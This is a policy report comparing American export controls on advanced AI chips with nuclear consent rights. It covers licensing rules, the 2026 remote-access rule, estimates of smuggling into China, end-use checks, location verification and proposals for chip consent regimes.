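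Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need a licence for the five added countries, provided that someone files monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Nuclear consent rights bind everyone in the buyer's country, wherever they are headquartered.

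Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are, and a company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, another law firm's briefing, dates this requirement to November 2023. Some exporters may have thought it had lapsed in May 2025, when the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau issued guidance clarifying that the requirement still applied.

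The table shows how the main rules relate to each other. Under a presumption of denial, officials will refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it.

| Transaction | Licence |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to a user in China | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets a list of conditions |
| More powerful chips to China | Presumption of denial |
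| Re-export of advanced chips to China, or transfer within China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company in another country | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Malaysia or the other four added countries | Required, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Case-by-case review |

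### H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, applications to sell H200s to China also faced a presumption of denial. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) relaxed this policy for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits, but Nvidia's newer, faster chips do not. The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

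An exporter has to certify several things to get a case-by-case review:

- Sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that those customers need.
- China will receive no more than half as much computing power, in that model of chip, as customers in the United States have received.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated.
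- The chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses.
- The buyer has physical security and checks its own customers, so that military and other prohibited users cannot reach the chips over a network.

The cap is cumulative, so if American customers had received 600,000 H200s by the date of the application, up to 300,000 in total could go to China. The cap protects American supply and the American lead in computing power. Section 131 has no similar condition, since the Energy Department does not have to consider whether a Japanese utility's fuel would leave American utilities short.

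If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also give the Bureau a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer needs the Bureau's permission to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model on other hardware.

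This condition is the closest that chip licensing comes to the nuclear rules on plutonium. Both extend American control from the exported item to something valuable that the buyer makes with it. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a company can copy model weights in minutes and keep the original. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A developer that trained a model on rented H200s could hardly do so without breaking the condition.

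The more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese buyer later wants to resell its H200s to another Chinese company, that is an in-country transfer and faces a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies if a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get American approval for chips in China than abroad. That seems odd if the aim is to keep computing power away from the Chinese government, though the rule does at least bring each shipment through an American laboratory first.

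### Licences for the Gulf

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are much more powerful than the H200. The department made its approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements.

It did not set out those requirements in its announcement, and American law generally keeps the contents of licence applications confidential. The Energy Department publishes notices that give the weight of plutonium in a few Australian fuel assemblies, but no such notice exists for a licence covering tens of thousands of chips.

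The conditions bind the two companies rather than their governments. In May 2025, as part of a partnership on AI, the Emirati government promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. That promise was much less exact than a 123 agreement and did not give the United States a right to approve each later transfer. The United States did not need that right, because its own regulations already required a licence.

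### Approving an operator in advance

In 2024 the Bureau extended its "validated end user" programme to data centres, which let approved operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Officials first examined an operator's security, ownership and customers. In return for approval, the operator had to send the Bureau reports and let American officials inspect the site.

This works like advance consent, but for a single company. If the company breaks the terms, officials can withdraw its approval without starting a dispute over a whole country's trade. The United States also has a right to inspect, which it lacks under most of its nuclear agreements.

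The programme's current terms are harder to establish because the diffusion rule changed them in January 2025 and the Bureau removed most of that rule in November 2026.

Some operators already have chips that they should not have received without a licence. Under the May 2026 guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres may keep using them "until further notice". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that the Bureau did not define the term. The firm advises data centres to recheck their duties whenever they take on new clients or add capacity. These operators have less certainty than a Japanese utility with advance consent.

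### Computing power for Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not legally have bought. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows this position without abandoning it.

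The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule while officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. The officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In an unusual step, the Bureau stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he or she had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written.

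#### How the rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates a licence requirement based on what a data centre does with the chips. It applies if all of these are true:

1. Someone exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world.
2. That person has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
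3. The computing power supplied to those companies exceeds 12 million TPP.

Under American export law, being aware that something is very likely counts as knowing it. A seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions. The Bureau expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. The German company in the earlier example could rent 700 of its chips to a Chinese company without a licence, but it would need one to rent out all 1,000, which have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

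The limit also applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H200s at one site and 400 at another, neither site exceeds the limit alone, but if the sites are linked, they count as 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

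A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work for running finished models, since each site can answer users' requests on its own, but it would be much less useful for training a large new model, which usually needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The limit is therefore better suited to slowing the training of advanced models than to keeping Chinese companies from using American chips.

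The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products and posts to show people. The Bureau does not think these systems pose the same threat to security. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on knowing what a customer runs on them.

#### Chips that are already abroad

The rule also applies if a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies after it has received its chips. The owner or operator then has to get a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

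In this respect the rule resembles the nuclear controls on reprocessing. A utility that reprocesses its fuel at home needs consent, even though it ships nothing abroad, because it is using American material in a new way. Similarly, the German company's chips stay in the same racks when it signs up a Chinese customer, but the Bureau can treat this as an in-country transfer because the definition includes a change of end use. An operator might reply that it is still renting out computing power and that only the customer is new.

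Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The Bureau cannot easily switch off or collect a chip already in Malaysia, but it can stop the operator from buying the next generation. This is a serious threat, at least while no other supplier can match Nvidia, because operators need new chips every few years to keep up with their competitors.

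The Bureau wrote about the legality of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster also describe those comments as "contestable". If renting out computing power needed no licence before November 2026, operators will reasonably ask how they could have broken the law by doing it.

#### Foreign components and foreign chip designers

Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small amount of American content. The new control has no such exemption, so it still applies to American chips after an Asian manufacturer builds them into its own server. The nuclear rules are less strict for European buyers on this point, because of the proportional rule for mixed fuel.

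The rule also affects companies that design their own chips. Factories that make or package advanced chips already have to presume that a chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show that a chip isn't controlled when its designer comes from a country subject to the licence requirement. Without that change, a designer in Singapore could more easily have had AI chips made in Taiwan instead of applying for a licence to buy Nvidia's.

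### Bills in Congress

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls explicitly to remote access, and the House has passed it. The November rule covers much of what the bill would, but the Export Control Reform Act applies to exporting and transferring items, and renting out a chip's computing power does not fit those words well. A clear law would make the rule harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to drop.

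Senators have introduced their own bills, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). One proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which would bring chip licensing closer to the Section 131b procedure for reprocessing. Another would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

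Any of these measures could also pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always enacts. The Export Control Reform Act became law that way in 2018.

### Regulation or promise

Because the United States makes its chip rules alone, it can change them quickly. The Bureau announced the November rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. By comparison, the United States waited 18 years for Euratom to accept the consent rights that Congress wanted.

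The speed also makes the rules less predictable. In less than two years the United States issued a worldwide licensing scheme, announced that it would not enforce it, relaxed its policy on H200s for China, and then restricted sales to five countries that had bought chips freely. Buyers of nuclear fuel complained in the 1970s about slower changes than these. A 123 agreement protects the buyer as well as the supplier, because neither government can rewrite it alone.

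Enforcement is the main weakness of controlling chip exports unilaterally. If a company in a country with a 123 agreement resells American fuel without consent, its government has broken a promise and has a reason to stop the company. If a Malaysian company resells American chips without a licence, it has violated American regulations but may not have broken any Malaysian law. American officials can investigate, but they need the local government's help to search a warehouse or question a witness. Singapore's police have helped in this way in the Megaspeed case.

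The Bureau evidently sees this problem, because it warned other governments in the November rule. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before selling them American goods. In effect, the United States is threatening governments over duties they never accepted. Some will cooperate anyway because they want the chips, as many buyers of nuclear fuel did when the United States was almost the only supplier.

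In March 2026 the administration considered requiring buyers of more than 200,000 chips to obtain assurances from their own government to the United States. This would have added a promise between governments to the licence, as in the nuclear system, but only for a few very large data centres. The Bureau did not include the idea among the changes it announced in November. A foreign company that buys that many chips may therefore need an American licence for what it does with them later, but no general rule requires its government to promise anything.

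## Could the United States tell if a chip were moved or misused?

The United States has no routine way to check where an exported AI chip is or what its owner does with it. Investigators have uncovered large diversions to China, but often only after the chips were gone. Electronic checks could soon show where many chips are, but finding out what someone is computing on them is much harder.

### How many chips have reached China?

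The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H200. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power on the central estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

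The researchers made two estimates and combined them. For one, they listed the allegations in indictments and press reports, which covered about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. Then they raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed, assuming that about a quarter comes to light. Suppose, for example, that half of the alleged chips reached China and that these were a quarter of the total:

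282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

Epoch AI's own calculation, which uses a range for each number, gave a median of 530,000. The other estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, and allows for buyers who import chips themselves. Its median was 700,000.

The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. In the simple calculation above, a share of 10 per cent would give 1.4 million and a share of 80 per cent about 180,000. Nobody has measured this share for chips, and Epoch AI chose its figure partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two estimates agree fairly well, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because they use some of the same cases.

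The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated the total for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. As part of that work, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

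Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, as American agencies' records of plutonium exports did in the 1990s.

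All these figures are for chips that physically entered China. They leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The main cases

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. One of the men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro, the American company that built the servers, and sat on its board. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The men face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of the servers reached China in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI thinks other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

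The other very large case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that officials were investigating when the Bureau announced its November 2026 rule. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unexplained, though Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none went to China.

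The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases together account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If either case turned out to be much smaller than it looks, the estimate based on allegations would fall substantially.

Smaller cases have gone further in court. In one, against the company Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. The Bureau also reports that its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but these cover every kind of export, including guns and aircraft parts.

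### End-use checks

The Bureau looks for diverted goods mainly through end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. The Bureau had only 11 or 12 such officers in 2025, according to Congress.wiki and Axios (2025), so each did roughly 140 checks a year, across all controlled goods.

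The numbers have since grown. In July 2026 the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Kessler (2026) also asked to increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and said his staff had more cases than they could handle.

The checks cover very few exports to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2024, against about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one in 10,000. Staff choose shipments that look risky, so the checks are more useful than a random sample of the same size.

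After each visit, staff give one of three ratings:

- **Favourable** means that the buyer has the goods and is using them as the licence and regulations allow.
- **Unfavourable** means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to someone else.
- **Unverified** means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate.

The auditors looked at 642 checks approved over five years and found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 other cases the result was unfavourable or unverified, but staff did not put the Chinese companies on a watch list until the auditors asked. More officers would not have fixed this, because the missing step was paperwork in Washington.

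#### What a visit can establish

A favourable check shows only that the chips were probably there that day, and even for that the inspector needs to know which chips to look for. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the Bureau's records show what exporters have shipped, not what a data centre holds now. Only data centres in the validated end user programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The American nuclear database has much the same gap.

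With a good list, an inspector would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 chips but has secretly sold 100. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

The inspector also has to be sure the equipment is real. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors during a visit.

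Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper test. The Bureau would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a day or two to deliver those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. A chip already in China would be hard to deliver in time. Owners would lose little, because data centres replace some chips anyway. One supercomputing centre with 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. But the Bureau would first need a register of each chip's owner, which it does not have.

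American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters story described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can reveal where one suspicious shipment goes, but not where chips are in general.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Location verification means confirming where an exported chip is by technical or physical means. The leading technical method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

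1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the time for the round trip.

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

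Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip to the chip and back takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the practical limit is nearer 100 kilometres, and the chip's processing time reduces it further.

For example, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. The chip cannot be in mainland China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. But if the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or near the server on a slow network, so a slow reply is only a reason to look further.

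The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Near a Chinese border, it works only if there are servers close to the data centre. It also works only when the chip is running and connected to a network, so it cannot track a chip in a crate or a warehouse. But if someone kept a list of chips due to report by a certain date, they could see which ones had not reported.

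The cost looks small compared with chip makers' profits. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They think the method could be working in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

#### What Nvidia offers

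Researchers have built a basic location check for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips and compare delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Data centres can choose whether to use it, so it may suit operators who want to track a large stock of chips, but smugglers are unlikely to use it.

Manufacturers have been cautious about making such checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could carry out the checks. Nvidia did not comment, and Foster said the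 company had put nothing in writing. Still, the prototype and Nvidia's own work make it hard to defend the claim that the checks are infeasible.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved its version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

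The department could choose inspections, company statements or location signals, so the mechanism need not be electronic. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an operator might have time to prepare. This is a fair point, though the department could require surprise visits in its own rules.

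The bill has not become law, but it is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, which members of his committee want included in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

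Supporters and sceptics disagree less about the technology than they appear to in public. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that delay measurements backed by physical inspections are the most workable approach. According to the report, they should produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but their shortcomings have had too little attention. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent organisation run the servers. Without such a body, a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was nearby while nobody knew it was supposed to be in Germany.

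Another objection concerns privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit surveillance, but the government would depend on companies to report their own customers.

### What a data centre knows about its customers

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

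The operator knows more. It knows who pays, how many chips each customer can use and for how long, and often how hard the chips are working. From these it can estimate the total computation:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

A customer running 1,000 H200s for 30 days at 40 per cent of each chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. Many chips working together for weeks suggest that the customer is training a large model, but they do not show what the model is for. Some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons design, may also need too little computing power to look unusual.

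Compliance with the November 2026 rule is simpler to check, because the limit depends on how much computing capacity Chinese companies receive, which an honest operator can read from its own records. The ownership checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires are harder. Operators can compare company registers with sanctions lists, and specialist software automates some of this, but a well-constructed chain of shell companies can defeat these checks.

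Avellar and Grunewald propose that operators report each large customer's total computation twice a year, with billing records to support it. They also want operators to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer can divide its work among several companies.

The rules contain much less about what customers run on the chips. Under guidance from May 2025, an American company may need a licence to help train a model if it knows the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from an arms-embargoed country. An operator that never looks at its customers' work will rarely know this, and its duty not to avoid obvious questions doesn't require it to read their code.

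#### Commercial and political objections

Customers may put trade secrets, medical records or unreleased models on rented chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) says that, under a draft rule the administration withdrew in March 2026, a data-centre operator that refused to disclose its customers would probably have got no chips, but disclosing them might have lost it their trust. It also argues that American inspections of servers and operating logs would turn data centres in Europe and South-East Asia into American "enclaves".

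Concern about these controls extends beyond China. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that even close American allies have called for computing power from non-American suppliers. She recommends technical methods that protect privacy. An operator might prove that a customer had stayed below a computing limit without handing over full logs. Such methods could more easily show how much computing a customer used than what the customer used it for.

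### Compared with nuclear inspection

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Each chip has its own serial number and key, so chips can be counted one by one, like whole fuel assemblies. If a data centre has 1,000 chips on its books and 960 in its racks, measurement error cannot explain the difference.

Their use is harder to measure, because the owner can copy or move a trained model without leaving a gap in any inventory.

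Nuclear inspectors also work for an international agency with permanent staff and a right of access that governments have accepted by treaty. No such agency exists for chips. The Bureau relies on its few dozen officials abroad and whatever the companies and host governments agree to provide.

Governments in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have to declare their nuclear material and the plants that hold it, which gives inspectors somewhere to start. No treaty requires them to declare data centres. Avellar and Grunewald recall that even with nuclear declarations, the IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s, partly because it relied so much on inspecting individual facilities. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. For chips, that would mean combining location checks with trade records, company ownership and intelligence.

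### Which breaches would show?

In the table, "soon" assumes that compulsory location checks start within a year or two and that somebody keeps a register of chips.

| Breach | Now | Soon |
|---|---|---|
| A known data centre sells many of its chips | Yes, if an officer visits with a good list | Yes, and probably much faster |
| Someone diverts a shipment before installation | Sometimes, through trackers, trade records or informants | Often, when the chips fail to report |
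| Someone moves a few chips to China | Rarely | Probably, if the checks cover those chips |
| A buyer resells chips to a Chinese-owned company in the same country | Only if someone traces the owner | Little better, unless the chips change sites |
| An operator rents too much capacity to an openly Chinese customer | Yes, in an audit | Yes, and routinely if reports become compulsory |
| The customer hides its Chinese ownership | Sometimes | Sometimes |
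| A permitted customer uses the chips for a forbidden purpose | Rarely | Rarely |

Most chips already smuggled into China would remain undetected. The House version of the Chip Security Act covers chips at export or transfer, and the owner of a smuggled H100 has little reason to install software that reports the chip's location.

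## Would nuclear-style consent rights work for AI chips?

Consent rights could work for large data centres, because each site would need only a few decisions a year. They would be much harder to apply to small batches of chips, and they would give little control over trained models, which are easy to copy. Nobody appears to have published a plan to govern AI chips through consent rights like those in a 123 agreement, but several proposals contain parts of such a plan.

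### Proposals so far

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that propose international controls borrow mostly from the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control treaties. The models Hatz describes do not appear to include a supplier's right to approve what a buyer does later.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) borrows from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It proposes a group of countries that would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI and keep advanced chips from countries outside the group. The group could expel a member that broke the rules and cut off its chip supply, but members would not have to ask before reselling chips or putting them to a new use. O'Keefe also warns that a country could accept shared chips and models and then leave. A consent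 right would not prevent that, because the United States would still need the country's help to get them back.

Other plans focus on tracking chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls. Its options include a unique number for each chip, a registry and audits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry that owners would have to update at every sale. A consent right goes further than a registry because it lets officials refuse a sale as well as learn about it.

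The closest match to a retransfer right is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Chip sales between member countries would have a presumption of approval, and an international body would track them. Sales to anyone outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial. The treaty would set these rules for every member, whereas under a 123 agreement the supplier decides.

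Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, comes closest to the structure of the nuclear system. He proposes three layers:

- a standard agreement between governments, with limits on where the chips go, how much computing power a country gets and what it uses the chips for
- approval of individual data-centre operators, with audits and inspections
- contracts between American companies and their foreign partners.

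Chavez compares the first layer to defence and security agreements, not nuclear ones, and does not include a separate American right to approve resale. For the third layer, he points to the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a 2024 contract between two companies, Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42. G42 agreed to keep out Chinese customers, and a joint committee meets every quarter to check compliance. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

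A bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would avoid much of the problem by keeping chips under American ownership. Tom's Hardware explains that "trusted" American companies could run the most powerful chips abroad and sell the computing power to allies. Foreign customers could not resell chips they never owned. This arrangement would suit American cloud companies better than countries such as Saudi Arabia that want to own their data centres.

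### Translating the nuclear rules

Most of the nuclear rules have a rough equivalent for chips.

| Nuclear rule | Chip equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to retransfer fuel abroad | Consent to resell or move chips abroad | Chips are small and easy to hide |
| No transfer to "unauthorized persons" | Consent to sell to a new owner in the same country | The buyer can hide who owns it |
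| Consent to reprocess | Consent to a new tenant or a new use | The change can happen overnight |
| Control over material "produced through the use of" exports | Control over models trained on the chips | Copies |
| Extra checks above 500 grams of plutonium | Extra checks above a set amount of computing | The amount that matters keeps falling |

Consent rights over resale are the easiest to apply to chips because a chip, like a fuel assembly, is a countable object with one owner. A change of tenant is harder to cover because a data centre can give a new customer 5,000 chips without anyone outside the building noticing, whereas reprocessing fuel takes months and requires a large, expensive plant. Officials could not approve every customer, so they would need a threshold for requiring consent.

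#### Setting a computing threshold

The 500-gram threshold in Section 131b is one-sixteenth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A similar limit on computing could start from the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The rule controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast transcript from January 2025. One-sixteenth of that is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H200s would take six months to perform that many, and 100,000 would take less than two days.

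The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, if at all. But the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, according to research that Egan cites. If this continued for five years, there would be 7.5 halvings:

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁷·⁵ ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

A training run that takes 100,000 H200s about a month today would then take 1,000 H200s about 16 days. A threshold that at first covered only the largest data centres would by then miss many dangerous training runs.

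Customers could also divide their work into pieces that each stay below the limit. The 1988 agreement with Japan dealt with a similar problem. According to GAO, Japan could send small amounts of unused plutonium fuel abroad for irradiation, up to 500 grams per shipment and per Japanese facility each year. A chip agreement could similarly limit both each training run and each customer's yearly total.

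#### Models as "produced" material

The proportional rule for mixed nuclear fuel would not work for an AI model. If a company did 40 per cent of the training on American chips and the rest on Chinese ones, no separate 40 per cent of the model would come from the American chips. The agreement would need a different rule, perhaps one covering any model trained with more than a set amount of American computing power.

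A consent right would also have to cover copies, modified versions and new models trained on the first model's answers. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. American officials can attach conditions to the weights, as they already do for some H200 sales, but they cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Consent would therefore be most useful before training starts, while the developer still needs thousands of chips in one place.

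### One data centre over five years

Suppose a company in a partner country builds a data centre with 100,000 H200s. That would be large but not extraordinary, since the biggest AI data centre reportedly had around 200,000 H100s in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The company's site would also have more than twice as many chips as El Capitan, the American supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations on 44,000.

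Over five years, the operator signs up 20 large tenants, and its tenants start 10 large training runs. The operator sells three batches of old chips to approved countries and wants to sell a fourth to one that is not approved. A Chinese company also buys one of the tenants. The table compares case-by-case consent, advance consent like Japan's, and GAO's intermediate option, in which the agreement sets the conditions but the buyer still has to request each approval.

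| Event | Case-by-case consent | Advance consent | GAO's middle course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new tenants | 20 full reviews | None | 20 quick checks |
| 10 large training runs | 10 full reviews | None | 10 quick checks |
| 3 sales to approved countries | 3 full reviews | None | 3 quick checks |
| 1 sale to another country | 1 full review | 1 full review | 1 full review |
| Chinese purchase of a tenant | 1 full review | None, unless the United States suspends its consent | 1 full review |
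| **Total** | **35 full reviews** | **1 full review** | **33 quick checks and 2 full reviews** |

Under the nuclear timetable of 1980, a full review could take 65 days, including the notice period. If a quick check took 10 days, the reviews would total 2,275 days under case-by-case consent, 460 under the middle course and 65 under advance consent. Many of the reviews would overlap, so the operator would not wait that long.

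Waiting still costs money. On the ChinaTalk podcast with chip analyst Dylan Patel, Heim put the price of an AI chip at about $30,000, so 100,000 would cost about $3 billion. If every chip stood idle for one 65-day review, the operator would lose 3.6 per cent of the chips' five-year working life, worth about $107 million. One 10-day check would cost about $16 million. The losses would be smaller if the operator found new tenants before the old ones left. But Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, points out that AI chips are soon overtaken by better ones, so delays early in a chip's life cost more.

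Case-by-case consent would also be a lot of work for the US government. This site would produce seven requests a year, and fourteen similar sites would produce about 100. That is about the number of extra applications the Bureau of Industry and Security expected from its new H200 policy for China.

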